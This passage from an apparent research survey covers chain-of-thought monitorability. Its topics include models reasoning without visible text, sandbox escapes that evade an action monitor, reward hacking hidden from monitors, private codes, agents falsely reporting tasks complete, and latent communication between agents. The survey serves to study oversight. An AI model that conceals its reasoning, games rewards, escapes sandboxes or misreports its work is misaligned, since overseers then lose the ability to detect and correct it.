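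The finding about perplexity is the most awkward for developers because pretraining makes a model better at predicting text, which is what perplexity measures. A developer could stop grading reasoning or avoid a particular architecture, but it can't give up better prediction without giving up much of the progress in its models. In *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*, draganover (2026) collected further evidence that perplexity and monitorability are strongly correlated and urged all leading laboratories to publish the relationship for their own models. A correlation across models can't separate the effect of perplexity from the effects of other improvements made at the same time, such as changes in size or design.

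The March study found that more reinforcement learning was associated with less control over reasoning, but OpenAI's November study reported that reinforcement learning can increase control. Both findings could be true if the effect depends on the tasks, the rewards or the starting model. Either way, the March result is not a safe basis for predicting that further training will keep controllability low.

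Rewards that depend on the reasoning text are a more direct risk. If a grader penalises a model for writing that it plans to cheat, the model may learn to keep cheating without writing about it. OpenAI tries to avoid such grading, but in 2026 it disclosed that some training runs had included it by accident. This affected GPT-5.4 Thinking, the Instant models from GPT-5.1 to GPT-5.4, GPT-5.3 mini and GPT-5.4 mini, but not GPT-5.5.

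OpenAI found no clear loss of monitorability in these models, though it could not rule out effects that are harder to measure. It still expects that enough pressure of this kind would damage monitorability, and it kept its policy of not grading reasoning. In Redwood Research's *A review of "Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL"*, an outside reviewer judged that OpenAI's evidence removed about 80 percent of the extra concern about deploying the models that the discovery would otherwise have caused. The incident suggests that a limited amount of accidental grading may do little harm, but it can't show how much is safe.

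The effect of grading probably also depends on what the grader rewards. *Predicting when RL training breaks chain of thought* describes experiments that paired different rewards for the reasoning with different rewards for the answer. In one task, the model had to track a series of coin flips and report the final state. A reward for writing out each state helps the model reach the right answer, so the two rewards work together and the reasoning stays useful. A penalty for mentioning coins would work against the reward for the answer and could push the model to track the coins less visibly. The researchers classified each pair in advance by how the two rewards would interact, and the classification predicted how monitorable the trained models were. Bakker and Anwar (2026) report in *Monitorability Is Trainable* that training can also improve monitorability.

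### GPT-6 Astra

Concern about lost monitorability became public in September 2026 with OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. Slashdot's *OpenAI's New Reasoning Technique Alarms AI Safety Experts* (2026) relays a report that the model would use "recurrent depth". An ordinary transformer, the standard design for language models, passes each token through its stack of layers once. A model with recurrent depth, also called a looped model, can pass it through some of the layers repeatedly. This lets the model do more computation before it writes the next token, and the extra computation doesn't appear in the text, so a monitor that reads only the text can't detect it.

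Constantin (2026) reported in *Astra appears to think without showing its work* that safety researchers said the model appeared to do less of its reasoning in visible text. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, warned against a race towards models that nobody can monitor. He had co-authored Korbak et al. (2025), which asked developers to measure and report monitorability. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* makes a more specific proposal.

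OpenAI's system card for Astra, its safety document for the model, confirmed a decline. According to *Astra is hard to monitor*, a commentary on the card, monitoring the chain of thought was substantially less effective for Astra than for Sol, an earlier OpenAI model. Astra had become much better at working without written reasoning and at controlling what it wrote. OpenAI attributed the decline to greater capability. It denied that architectural changes, including recurrent depth, were the cause, and said it had put no direct pressure on the reasoning.

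OpenAI's November study found that some design changes do improve how well models work without written reasoning, which makes the denial about architecture harder to assess. Both can be true if recurrent depth contributed little in Astra's case, but outsiders can't check this without a version of the model that lacks the loops. *Astra is hard to monitor* points out that OpenAI's account also leaves out the pretraining data, which may now include many descriptions of labs monitoring chains of thought. A model could learn from these that someone reads its reasoning.

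If OpenAI is right that general capability caused the decline, it would recur in every stronger model. This would be worse than if recurrent depth were to blame, because developers could stop using that design.

### The AI Security Institute's figures

UK AISI tests models from several developers before release, so its results show whether the decline extends beyond OpenAI. In May 2026, *Loss of Oversight* (Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues) drew on 25 expert interviews to assess how oversight of AI was likely to change. In December 2026, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues reported in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* that many properties that make models monitorable were weakening, some faster than they had expected.

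In one series of tests, models had to solve mathematics problems without written working. The researchers rated each problem by how long a strong competition student would need to solve it. 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the findings, says that GPT-6 Astra could solve problems that would take such a student about 40 minutes, compared with about 6 minutes for the best model tested earlier. This increase greatly enlarges the set of tasks for which a model might not need to write anything down.

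The institute also asked models to leave specified content out of their reasoning. Recent models did this better than older ones but still had trouble when the reasoning ran to tens of thousands of words. The report has no figures for how often models leave things out in ordinary use, without such instructions.

If reasoning text becomes uninformative, monitors will have to rely more on what agents do. The institute tested a monitor that saw agents' actions but not their reasoning as they tried to escape from a simulated sandbox, an isolated environment that restricts what an agent can reach. In the most weakly protected sandbox, Claude Mythos 5.2 escaped without setting off an alarm in 45 percent of the attempts it carried out, compared with less than 15 percent for earlier models. The newest model tested, whose developer the institute did not name, did so in 32 percent.

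The 45 percent figure leaves out refusals. Mythos 5.2 refused in 64 percent of runs, so it escaped unnoticed in about 16 percent of all runs. The institute tested a pre-release version with its safeguards switched off, and the monitor caught nearly all the escapes that required the most complicated actions. The results therefore don't measure the risk from the released model. They also can't show whether a monitor that read the reasoning would have caught more escapes. They do suggest that watching actions alone is becoming a weaker substitute for reading the reasoning, at least where the protection is poor.

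### Which kind of decline the evidence supports

The evidence is strongest that models now do more reasoning without writing it down. UK AISI measured a large increase in what a model can do without written reasoning, OpenAI reported the same change in Astra, and OpenAI's November study identifies lower perplexity as one source of it. Google DeepMind has also acknowledged that Gemini 4 Argon is less monitorable than its previous models, though this doesn't show why. A better monitor can't recover reasoning that a model never wrote. A developer could require longer written reasoning or choose a smaller model, but a model that already knows the answer can write a long explanation that had little to do with finding it.

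There is also growing evidence that models write with a reader in mind. In 96 percent of runs in one pre-release test, Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated. Gemini 4 Argon wrote that evaluators were reading its chain of thought. OpenAI found that its agents wrote much less reasoning once they learned that a monitor was watching. These observations show awareness and, in the last case, a change in behaviour, but they don't show that the models used their awareness to hide misconduct. A monitor can learn something useful when a model writes about its evaluators. A model that took them into account without mentioning them would be more dangerous.

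The evidence for changed meanings is weaker. o3's vocabulary shows that words can shift during training, but nobody has shown that such shifts caused the decline reported in 2026. When OpenAI's agents tried to alter their own logs and weaken the monitoring of internal work, their reasoning about it remained transparent, as 凤凰网科技 also reports. METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, found no evidence that models had successfully tampered with their reasoning. Still, a model could score the same on both proxies while its words came to mean something different, so researchers would have to look for this separately, for example with the rewording test.

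Despite these trends, UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) treats using one AI agent to monitor another as a core part of oversight. The institute considers monitors most useful when misbehaviour is hard to disguise or requires long reasoning. It has seen no sign that the trends will reverse by themselves, so the range of misbehaviour that requires long written reasoning may keep shrinking.

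## Text trained for a weaker or independent reader

A monitor usually has to work with whatever reasoning results from training. A developer can instead include a reader in training and reward the model for text that this reader can check, learn from or use to predict the model's output. How much this helps people depends on which reader the developer chooses.

### Solutions that a small model has to check

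In *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues at OpenAI (2024) first trained a model from the GPT-4 family on school mathematics without a weaker or independent reader, using a reward for correct answers and only a small KL penalty. The model became very accurate, but its solutions grew longer as it solved each question in several ways. Late in training, the solutions were largely unintelligible, even when the answers were right.

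Human contractors then had 45 seconds to judge whether each solution was correct. They reliably judged solutions from before the training, but were slower and less accurate with later ones. The decline was greatest on questions that the model could not reliably solve, where checking matters most.

To make solutions easier to check, Kirchner and colleagues used a game between a large model, the prover, and a small one, the verifier. The prover's instructions give it one of two roles. In the helpful role it should write correct solutions that convince the verifier, and in the sneaky role it should write wrong solutions that convince the verifier. Each round has three steps:

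1. Train the verifier, from its starting weights, to tell correct solutions from incorrect ones.
2. Freeze the verifier and train the prover in both roles, also from its starting weights.
3. Add the new prover's solutions to the verifier's training examples for the next round.

For each solution, let $V'$ be the verifier's score minus the average score for that batch of solutions to the same problem. A solution fits the role if it is correct in the helpful role or incorrect in the sneaky one. The reward is

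$$R = \begin{cases} V' & \text{if } V' > 0 \text{ and the solution fits the role} \\ -V' & \text{if } V' > 0 \text{ and it does not} \\ -1 & \text{if } V' \le 0 \end{cases}$$

A solution from the helpful prover that scores 0.6 above average therefore earns 0.6 if it is correct and −0.6 if it is wrong. The game is designed to achieve completeness and soundness. Completeness means that the helpful prover writes correct solutions and the verifier accepts them. Soundness means that no prover of the same kind can get a wrong solution past the verifier. Real models satisfy both conditions only approximately.

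Sneaky solutions from early rounds were often nonsense. In one, the prover looked for clues in the meaning of the word "lemonade". Later solutions hid small errors in otherwise sensible work. In one of these, the prover gave 1,150 divided by 400 as 3.25 instead of 2.875, so a painting job seemed to need four gallons of paint instead of three. The verifier had to learn to catch such errors, and the helpful prover had to write solutions that the verifier could tell apart from the sneaky ones.

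In the main human study, 75 contractors made almost 16,000 judgments. They became faster and more accurate at judging the helpful prover's solutions over successive rounds. By the end, these solutions were as legible as the starting model's, and the prover was much more accurate than that model. It was still less accurate than the model trained only for correct answers, a gap that Kirchner and colleagues call a "legibility tax".

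This tax may be avoidable. The prover used the same text to work out the answer and to justify it. Kirchner and colleagues suggest that a second model could instead turn unrestricted reasoning into a readable proof, but they did not test this. They also note that stopping the correctness-only training earlier would have given a less accurate but more legible model for comparison.

### How weak the verifier should be

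Training went similarly when the verifier had between a thousandth and about a sixtieth of the prover's computing power. When the verifier had a ten-thousandth, training became unstable and the prover wrote poor, repetitive solutions. When the verifier was as large as the prover, the prover's solutions were accurate but hard to follow, and the verifier did not become harder to fool over successive rounds.

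Kirchner and colleagues suggest that a very small verifier can't do the checking at all, and that a prover can easily predict the mistakes of a verifier much like itself. They can't rule out that they chose poor training settings at these two extremes. The human data for the equal-sized verifier also come from a pilot study with design flaws.

In another experiment, the prover had no roles and its reward was only the small verifier's score. The verifier generally became harder to fool, but this training did not significantly improve how well people judged the solutions, again in the flawed pilot.

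The reward formula also affected the provers' writing styles. Under an alternative that put correctness before convincingness, the helpful and sneaky provers wrote so differently that a tiny classifier could tell them apart throughout training. A verifier can then score well by recognising the style without checking the mathematics. This convention is specific to the verifier, and a person who didn't know which style went with which role could not use it. Under the main reward, the styles also differed in early rounds but were hard to distinguish by the last round.

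### Explanations that a student model can follow

The reader can also be a student. Cetin, Zhao and Tang (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning Teachers of Test Time Scaling*, gave a teacher model both a question $q$ and its solution $s$, and asked for an explanation $t$ that connects them. A fixed student model then read the question and explanation. Leaving out some small terms, the teacher's reward is

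$$R = \text{avg} \log p_S(s \mid q, t) \;-\; \lambda\, \text{avg}\, \mathrm{KL}\big(P(t \mid q, s) \,\|\, p_S(t \mid q)\big)$$

Here $P$ gives the teacher's probabilities and $p_S$ the student's, and both averages are over tokens. The first part is higher when the explanation raises the student's probability for the solution. It has the same form as the reward in the translation game, and a teacher can score well on it by copying the solution into the explanation. The second part penalises steps to which the student assigns low probability, given the question and the explanation so far.

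Suppose the question is to find the smallest value of $x^4 + 4x^2 + 4$. An explanation that opens with "4" gets a large penalty, because a student who has seen only the question has little reason to expect that number. If the explanation begins with the facts that neither $x^4$ nor $4x^2$ can be negative and that both are zero at $x = 0$, the 4 becomes easy to predict.

Cetin and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter teacher and used its explanations to train new students. The table gives the students' average scores on two mathematics tests and one science test. The comparison data are chains of thought that the far larger DeepSeek-R1 generated and another model cleaned up.

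| Student's training data | 7-billion-parameter student | 32-billion-parameter student |
|---|---|---|
| None | 39.2 | 53.2 |
| Tidied R1 reasoning | 46.6 | 71.5 |
| Trained teacher's explanations | 49.5 | 73.2 |
| Explanations from a teacher trained without the second part | 34.1 | – |

Without the second part of the reward, the teacher learned to copy the solution, and students trained on its output did worse than before. With that part included, explanations rewarded for their effect on a small student also helped a larger one. The lead over R1's reasoning is less certain, because one of the tests has only 30 questions, so each question moves the overall average by 1.1 points.

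The explanations also helped on a task the teacher had not been trained on, combining given numbers to reach a target. Students that learned from the teacher's explanations did better than models trained directly on the task with reinforcement learning.

All the students were Qwen2.5 models, as were the teacher and the student that supplied the reward, so these tests would miss a convention that only Qwen models share. The tests also measured what models learned from thousands of explanations and did not check whether a person could follow one.

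### Reasoning that reveals the output

In *Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory*, Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026) reward a chain of thought for how much it reveals about the output that follows. They measure this as mutual information, the amount by which knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. Lowe and colleagues used the same measure to compare agents' messages with their next actions.

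Suppose a model asked to write a program cheats half the time. If it always announces truthfully whether it will cheat, the mutual information between the announcement and its behavior is one bit. It is also one bit if the model always announces the opposite of what it will do. As Bakker and Anwar point out, mutual information measures how predictable the output is, regardless of what the words normally mean.

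To estimate it, the model writes $n$ responses to the same prompt $x$, each with reasoning $z_i$ and output $o_i$. The score compares how probable an output is after its own reasoning with its average probability after all the chains of thought:

$$\hat{I}_i = \log \pi(o_i \mid x, z_i) - \log \frac{1}{n} \sum_{k=1}^{n} \pi(o_i \mid x, z_k)$$

With four responses, an output might have a probability of 0.4 after its own reasoning and 0.1 after the reasoning from each of the other three. The average is 0.175, so the score is $\ln(0.4/0.175)$, or about 0.83. If the output is equally probable after all four, the score is zero. Training divides the score by the output's length so long outputs gain no advantage. The method doesn't need a monitor or a record of which outputs were cheats.

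Anwar and colleagues tested this reward on tasks with deliberate flaws, such as a mathematics task that counted any negative number as a correct answer. Even when the reward depended only on the task, models in two of the three settings learned to write plausible reasoning and then exploit the flaw. Adding a reward for passing a monitor's check of the reasoning made this worse in all three.

When the researchers also rewarded mutual information, the monitor remained much more accurate. Cheating disappeared from a programming task, never took hold in the mathematics task, and fell in a task of translating mathematics into the proof language Lean. A model judge rated from 0 to 4 how completely the reasoning accounted for the answer. Adding the mutual information reward to the task and monitor rewards raised this rating from 1.7 to 2.6 in programming and from 1.0 to 2.5 in Lean, but hardly changed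 it in mathematics. Legibility ratings were close to 4 under every reward, including for models that hid their cheating.

### When the reader is the writer

The probabilities in the mutual-information score come from the model that wrote the reasoning. A private code therefore scores as well as plain English if the model can decode it. Anwar and colleagues looked for such a code by training models on equations such as $32u + 4 = 3044$. They rewarded both correct answers and reasoning that led a monitor to predict a wrong answer. A model could earn both rewards by reasoning in a way that only it could decode.

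Without the mutual-information reward, a 3-billion-parameter model fooled the monitor by leaving out steps and doing them internally. Its accuracy fell from almost 100 percent to about 60. With the mutual-information reward, five training runs went three different ways:

- In one run, the model stopped trying to fool the monitor, wrote out nearly every step and solved almost all the equations.
- In three runs, it partly fooled the monitor, sometimes by writing mistakes that it ignored when giving the answer.
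- In one run, it wrote reasoning that the monitor could not decode and earned the highest mutual-information score of all, but it failed at the equations.

In the last of these, the monitor was instructed not to reject reasoning merely for being incomplete, so leaving out steps no longer worked well. The same instructions did not lead a 7-billion-parameter model to develop a code. With the mutual-information reward, the monitor judged that model's reasoning almost as accurately as if the model had never had a reason to deceive. Under the original instructions, the monitor still wrongly rejected about 80 percent of the model's reasoning.

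A private code can therefore appear under this reward, though here it required strong pressure to deceive, and the model lost its ability to do the task. A more capable model might lose less of that ability. Anwar and colleagues suggest calculating the score with another model's probabilities, since a code that model couldn't decode would give it little information. They did not try this, and expect it to make the estimates and the training harder.

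### Repairing reasoning that training had degraded

Bakker and Anwar keep the same model as writer and reader but limit how far its reading can change. They penalise the model if the same prompt and reasoning lead to different outputs than they did in the starting model. For example, if "punk" used to lead to an output about a punk, the model is penalised if it now leads to one about a child. The model can still change which reasoning it writes. They also cap the reward for the most informative quarter of responses, so that training concentrates on the rest.

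They applied the method to three models with damaged reasoning. The clearest results come from a 7-billion-parameter model that had learned to cheat on programming tests and hide it from a monitor. The table shows the effect of further training. "Cheats caught" is the share of remaining cheats that the monitor flagged, and "false alarms" is the share of non-cheating programs that it flagged.

| Further training | Programs that cheat | Correct programs | Cheats caught | False alarms |
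|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 86.3% | 11.2% | 1.4% | 2.9% |
| Reward for longer reasoning | 64.4% | 26.5% | 3.9% | 3.0% |
| Mutual information, no limit | 10.7% | 20.7% | 54.5% | 20.1% |
| Mutual information with the limit | 26.6% | 48.6% | 37.4% | 3.9% |

The full method reduced cheating and more than quadrupled the share of correct programs, though the monitor still missed over 60 percent of the remaining cheats. Longer reasoning alone can't explain the improvement, because the model rewarded for length wrote about as much.

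Before this training, the second model, GPT-OSS-120B, had learned from invented documents to hide product defects from customers and to conceal this in its reasoning. After the training, it denied defects in 24.5 percent of relevant conversations, down from 55.6 percent, and a monitor caught 93.1 percent of its denials, up from 39.5 percent.

The third was another copy of GPT-OSS-120B, trained to keep its reasoning short. That training lowered its monitorability on science questions only slightly, from 3.79 to 3.48 on a four-point scale, as rated by a model judge. The method recovered 56 percent of this loss and kept 80 percent of the reduction in length, but rewarding longer reasoning worked about as well.

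Bakker and Anwar also checked whether the programming model's reasoning had taken on a new meaning during the repair. They had the version from before the repair write programs using the repaired model's reasoning. Its programs were correct 47.6 percent of the time, compared with 48.2 percent for the repaired model and 12.0 percent when the old version used its own reasoning. The old version could use the new reasoning almost as well as the repaired model could, so the gain didn't depend on a convention invented during the repair. The test can't rule out a convention that both versions already shared.

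The training also helped models that had taken no part in it. In a further experiment, the researchers trained a small DeepSeek model on harmful requests and had two outside models predict from its partial reasoning whether its answer would be safe. On one benchmark, one outside model's accuracy, averaged over safe and unsafe answers, rose from 60.5 to 70.2 percent, and the other's rose from 63.8 to 74.6 percent. In the two mutual-information studies, only models judged legibility, so how much the training helps people remains unknown.

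### Which readers help

Kirchner and colleagues ran the only study covered here that directly tests a weaker reader with human judges. Their results support using a verifier much smaller than the writer but still able to check its work. They tested only one family of models on easy mathematics with known answers, and a small verifier may not be able to check a proof at the frontier of research.

Some experiments support keeping the reader fixed. In the game with cartoon scenes, a frozen listener made two of three speakers easier for people to understand. Bakker and Anwar's limit partly freezes the reader, and removing it raised false alarms fivefold in the programming task and cut accuracy on science questions from 46.6 to 27.4 percent. But the limit also restrains changes in behaviour, so these results can't isolate the effect of a fixed reader.

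If a reader is never retrained, a writer can learn to exploit its weaknesses. Kirchner and colleagues made their verifier harder to fool by retraining it between rounds on the prover's latest attempts to fool it. They kept the verifier frozen while the prover trained and restarted both models each round, which gave the two models less opportunity to develop a private convention. They did not measure how much the restarts contributed.

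The case for a reader that doesn't share the writer's weights is mostly theoretical. Anwar and colleagues show that the writer's own model is best able to interpret its reasoning, however strange the wording, so it is useful for decoding a private code but unsuitable for discouraging one. The poor results with an equal-sized verifier from the same family fit this argument, but the verifier's size could equally explain them.

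Training language models against several different readers also remains an unproven idea. Kirchner and colleagues' successive verifiers all started from the same weights, and Cetin and colleagues used a single student for the reward. In signalling games, adding a third agent forced the others to share one code, but that code still looked arbitrary to a person. Using a variety of language models may not make text readable to people either, since some garbled prompts work on models from several developers. A developer would therefore still have to test the text on people.

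## Messages and summaries passed between language-model agents

Teams of language-model agents divide a task among copies of one model or among different models, each with its own role. Liu (2026) describes the usual arrangement in *Beyond Tokens*: a planner proposes a strategy in ordinary language, a critic replies, and a coder edits the plan. Their messages coordinate the work and leave a log that a person can read.

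### What agents pass on

A coordinating agent sends instructions to other agents, which send back reports. Agents may also share notes, such as a file listing what they have tried. An agent working alone on a long task writes summaries for itself because the model's context window, the amount of text it can take in at once, is limited. When the window fills up, the system has the model summarise its work so far, removes the full record from the window and continues from the summary. If the summary wrongly states that a test passed, the model may have nothing left in its context to correct the error.

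Developers shape most messages between agents only through prompting. They describe the role and the format, but no training rewards the model for how well the next agent does with the message. Zhou, Feng and colleagues (2025), in *Why do AI agents communicate in human language?*, call natural language the default medium in popular frameworks such as AutoGen and CrewAI. A clearly worded message can still be false, and Zhou and colleagues cite research in which agents described a task as complete without taking the necessary action.

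Other messages come from models trained on the final result, such as the query writer, document selector and answering model that Chen, Yan and colleagues trained together. In *MemAgent*, Yu, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a model to write notes for its own later use. The model reads a long document in pieces, rewrites a fixed-length block of notes after each piece, then answers a question from the notes. Training rewards every round of note-writing based on the final answer. The same weights write and read the notes, so training could change the writing and reading together, as it can with a chain of thought. Both studies measured answer quality, but neither tested how well a person could use the messages.

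### Optima's reward for readable messages

An earlier project put readability into the reward. Chen, Yuan and colleagues (2024), in *Optima*, trained one Llama 3 8B model to play both members of a pair. In some tasks, each agent received half of the documents, so neither could answer the question alone. In others, one agent solved a problem and the other criticised the solution. The reward for a conversation $\tau$ was

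$$R(\tau) = R_{\text{task}}(\tau) - \lambda_{\text{token}} R_{\text{token}}(\tau) + \lambda_{\text{loss}} \frac{1}{R_{\text{loss}}(\tau)}$$

$R_{\text{task}}$ is the score of the final answer. $R_{\text{token}}$ is the conversation's length divided by that of the longest conversation sampled for the same question. $R_{\text{loss}}$ measures how improbable the conversation's least predictable message is under the original model, so this term favours text that the original model might have written.

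For the tasks with split documents, $\lambda_{\text{token}}$ was 0.6 and $\lambda_{\text{loss}}$ was 1. Suppose two conversations both reach the right answer and score 1 for it. The first is half as long as the longest conversation and has a loss of 2, so its reward is 1 − 0.3 + 0.5 = 1.20. The second is a tenth as long as the longest, but its clipped wording has a loss of 4, so its reward is 1 − 0.06 + 0.25 = 1.19, slightly lower than the first's.

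The system sampled many conversations, trained the model on the best ones and repeated the cycle. The most balanced version alternated this with training on pairs of better and worse messages. The table compares its score and average number of tokens generated per question with those of two prompted systems.

| Task | Debate in ordinary language | Prompted to be terse | Optima |
|---|---|---|---|
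| 2WikiMultiHopQA, split documents | 25.9 (544 tokens) | 24.7 (118) | 74.2 (55) |
| HotpotQA, split documents | 28.4 (571) | 28.2 (98) | 55.6 (63) |
| ARC-Challenge, solver and critic | 71.4 (478) | 60.2 (221) | 77.1 (88) |
| MATH, solver and critic | 29.8 (1,518) | 26.1 (644) | 29.3 (488) |

With split documents, the instruction to be terse accounted for most of the savings, but only training raised the scores. Some of the improvement probably came from training on each specific dataset, since a model trained only on HotpotQA scored 54.5 on 2WikiMultiHopQA, compared with 74.2 after training on that dataset.

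When Chen and colleagues removed the readability term, scores fell in all six comparisons, by 0.1 to 7.5 points, and messages became shorter in five of them. In one example, two agents had to work out which of two films came out more recently. Without the term, the first agent sent "1968" and named the other film as its answer before learning when that film came out. The second sent "2011" and the same answer. The answer was right, but a person reading the exchange would have to guess which year belonged to which film. With the term, each agent sent a short list labelling the film and its release year, and they answered only after exchanging these lists.

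In another example from Chen and colleagues, two agents trained without the term reasoned very briefly and agreed on a wrong answer. With the term, the first agent made the same mistake but wrote out its steps, and the second corrected it. Readable text helped the agents solve the task, much as the fluency score did in the translation game.

The prompts for most tasks worked against the readability term by discouraging ordinary prose. They stated that "Natural language is suitable for human, but not for you" and encouraged the agents to use code or an "agent communication language". Chen and colleagues report no test with human readers. Their only numerical measure of readability is the loss in the reward, which can be low for a fluent but false statement.

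### Conventions without training

Agents can also develop shared habits while their weights stay fixed. In *Emergent social conventions and collective bias in LLM populations* (Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli, 2025), groups of language-model agents played a naming game. Each round paired two agents at random, and both earned points if they chose the same name from a list. Each agent saw only a record of its own recent rounds, yet whole groups came to agree on one name.

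Groups sometimes favoured particular names even when agents tested individually showed no preference, so testing agents one at a time can miss a convention that appears only when they interact. A minority that always used a different name could make the rest of the group switch. Because the agents chose names from a fixed list, the game can't show whether their messages would become unreadable.

### Passing internal states instead of words

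In latent communication, one model gives another its internal numerical states instead of words. At each layer, a transformer computes a hidden state for each token, which is a list of numbers, often thousands long. Each layer also computes a key and a value for the token from these states. When the model processes a later token, it compares that token with the earlier keys to set the weight of each value. It stores the keys and values in a KV cache to avoid recomputing them.

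Zou, Qiu and colleagues (2025), in *Latent Collaboration in Multi-Agent Systems*, built a system called LatentMAS that passes on these caches and needs no training. In one arrangement, copies of the same model act as planner, critic, refiner and solver:

1. The planner reads the question and its instructions, which fills its cache.
2. Instead of choosing a word, it feeds its final hidden state back in as the next input, and repeats this up to 80 times.
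3. The system copies the planner's whole cache, which covers the question, the instructions and these wordless steps.
4. It places the copy in front of the critic's own cache, layer by layer, so the critic can use the planner's states as if they were earlier parts of its own context.
5. The critic and the refiner work in the same way, and only the solver writes text.

A final hidden state $h$ doesn't resemble the inputs a model normally receives, so step 2 first converts it into an input $e$ with a fixed matrix:

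$$e = hW_a, \qquad W_a \approx W_{\text{out}}^{\dagger} W_{\text{in}}$$

$W_{\text{in}}$ and $W_{\text{out}}$ hold the model's input and output vectors for each token, and the dagger marks a pseudo-inverse. The matrix roughly turns a token's output vector into the same token's input vector.

LatentMAS was about four times as fast as the same teams communicating in text and generated 71 to 84 percent fewer tokens. Accuracy improved only slightly. Zou and colleagues report average gains of 2.8 and 4.6 percent for two team designs, but the 24 results they list for Qwen3 models under each design show average gains of only about 1.5 and 0.8 percentage points. On medical exam questions, almost all of the gain over a single model came from using a team, since Qwen3-8B scored 53.0 percent alone, 75.0 in a text-based team and 75.3 in LatentMAS.

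Copies of one model can use each other's caches because they represent information in the same way. Different models need a translator. Fu, Min and colleagues (2025), in *Cache-to-Cache*, trained a network called a fuser to connect two models whose weights stayed frozen. Both models read the question. At layer $n$ of the receiver, the fuser $F_n$ combines the receiver's cache $C_n$ with the cache $C^S_{G(n)}$ from a matching layer of the sender, and adds the result to the receiver's cache:

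$$C_n^{\text{fused}} = C_n + F_n\left(C_n,\; C^S_{G(n)}\right)$$

A learned gate can switch off the addition at any layer. Training adjusts the fuser so that the receiver predicts reference responses better.

Fusing the sender's and receiver's caches gave average accuracy 3.1 to 5.4 points higher than having the sender write its analysis in words, with Qwen3-0.6B as the receiver and three different senders. In one pairing, writing the analysis took 1.3 seconds and fusing the caches took 0.09. But the comparison favours cache fusion, because the fuser learned from 500,000 examples and the text-based system had no comparable training.

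Another of their tests suggests that the second model's knowledge contributed little. Over four benchmarks, the receiver averaged 37.0 percent alone, 46.4 percent when the fuser connected it to a copy of itself, and 48.0 percent when connected to Qwen2.5-0.5B.

### Whether the receiver uses the content

A cache can improve results without conveying anything about the question. To test whether this was the case in LatentMAS, Cheng, Das and Ramnath (2026), in *When Does Latent Communication Pay?*, swapped its caches. They gave the sender a list of invented names and code words that the receiver could not see. Qwen3-8B answered all 1,500 questions about the list correctly with the right cache, but only about a quarter with a cache from an irrelevant list, which is what guessing among the four options would achieve. LatentMAS can therefore pass on specific facts.

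On standard benchmarks, where the receiver was also given the question, the Qwen3 models did about as well with a cache made from a different question as with one made from the same question. The tests indicated that the difference was within 2.8 points in either direction, which is the average improvement over text that Zou and colleagues had reported. On the medical questions, replacing the cache with zeros lowered the score by 14.7 points, while using another question's cache lowered it by 0.4. The receiver benefited from having a cache but made little use of the information in it about the question.

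Zhang and Emu (2026), in *Do Latent Channels Actually Communicate?*, found that the message's content mattered more in one case. On MATH-500, the message raised Qwen3-4B's accuracy by 15.0 points. A message from another problem raised it by 8.3 points, so the remaining 6.7 depended on having the right message. For Qwen3-8B, most of the gain came from having any message, even one from another problem.

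Cheng and colleagues detected no transfer of question-specific information through the released Cache-to-Cache fuser. This may be partly because Fu and colleagues trained the fuser only on cases where both models read the same text, so training never required it to supply facts that the receiver lacked.

### Are words a lossy channel?

The case for latent communication starts with the information a model loses when it writes. A sentence might state the sender's conclusion but leave out its uncertainty and the alternatives it considered. Zhou and colleagues point out that many different internal states can lead to the same sentence, so a receiver can't recover the original state from the text. They argue that these errors build up over repeated exchanges. According to Liu, one token from a typical vocabulary conveys at most about 15 to 17 bits, while a hidden state of 4,096 numbers can hold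 more than 40,000.

These figures compare one token with a whole state, but a message can contain hundreds of tokens. Much of the state may be irrelevant to the receiver's task, so losing it may do no harm. Liu recognises both points and concludes that latent channels are not better in general. In LatentMAS, another copy of the model could rebuild the cache from the text the sender read by repeating the sender's steps, so passing the cache saves computation but adds no information.

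Whether passing states saves time depends on the equipment. Liu points out that passing states is faster only if setting up the transfer, converting the states, sending them and inserting them into the receiver takes less time in total than the writing and reading avoided. The sending time is the size of the data divided by the speed of the connection, so a two-gigabyte cache takes 0.2 seconds to send at ten gigabytes per second, but 20 seconds at 0.1 gigabytes per second.

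A person can also read messages written in words to find where a task went wrong, a company can log them, and a developer can give them to another model to check. A cache is much less portable than text. *Think Before You Speak* (2026) describes a way to combine caches from models of different sizes without training, but it requires caches with the same dimensions and was tested only on Qwen3 models that share a tokenizer.

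LatentMAS has a "debug mode" that partly makes up for the missing text. Each agent writes a readable response from the same context it uses to produce its internal states, but the system passes on only those states. Zou and colleagues checked 100 school mathematics problems by hand. The readable text was correct for 77 of the 80 problems the system answered correctly and wrong for 18 of the 20 it answered incorrectly. The text is useful for finding errors, but these results don't show that it describes what the agent passed on. Easy problems would tend to produce correct text and correct answers even if the two were otherwise largely unrelated.

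For systems that need human oversight, Liu suggests sending a short text alongside the internal states. The text may not match those states, however, and Liu cites evidence that checking only the text can miss tampering with the cache.

Numerical messages can also be designed to be readable. Song, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Towards High Semantic Fidelity*, gave small game-playing agents messages built by combining random vectors that stood for objects, attributes and values. Anyone with the list of vectors can reverse the operations and recover, for example, an enemy's remaining health. The designers must define this vocabulary in advance, which suits a game better than open-ended work.

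### Brevity, joint training and internal states

Each of these pressures makes messages unreadable in its own way.

| Pressure | Typical effect on a message | Does it require training? | Possible remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brevity | Missing labels and steps, abbreviations | No | A larger length limit or a readability term |
| Joint training | Broken grammar, or familiar words with new meanings | Yes | An anchor to human language, or a frozen consumer |
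| States instead of words | No text at all | Not between copies of one model | Text sent alongside, or a format designed for decoding |

A reader can often work out what a brief message omits from the task, as with the two film dates. This is harder when agents invent abbreviations, as the commercial models did when treating an imaginary alien under a tight character limit. The effects of joint training are harder to notice because the messages can look normal, as with "punk" for "child".

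Passing internal states, such as a cache, removes the readable message immediately, but the loss is obvious to a human reader. It doesn't require language drift, because copies of a model can use each other's states without a private code. A trained fuser, however, learns a translation for one particular pair of models.

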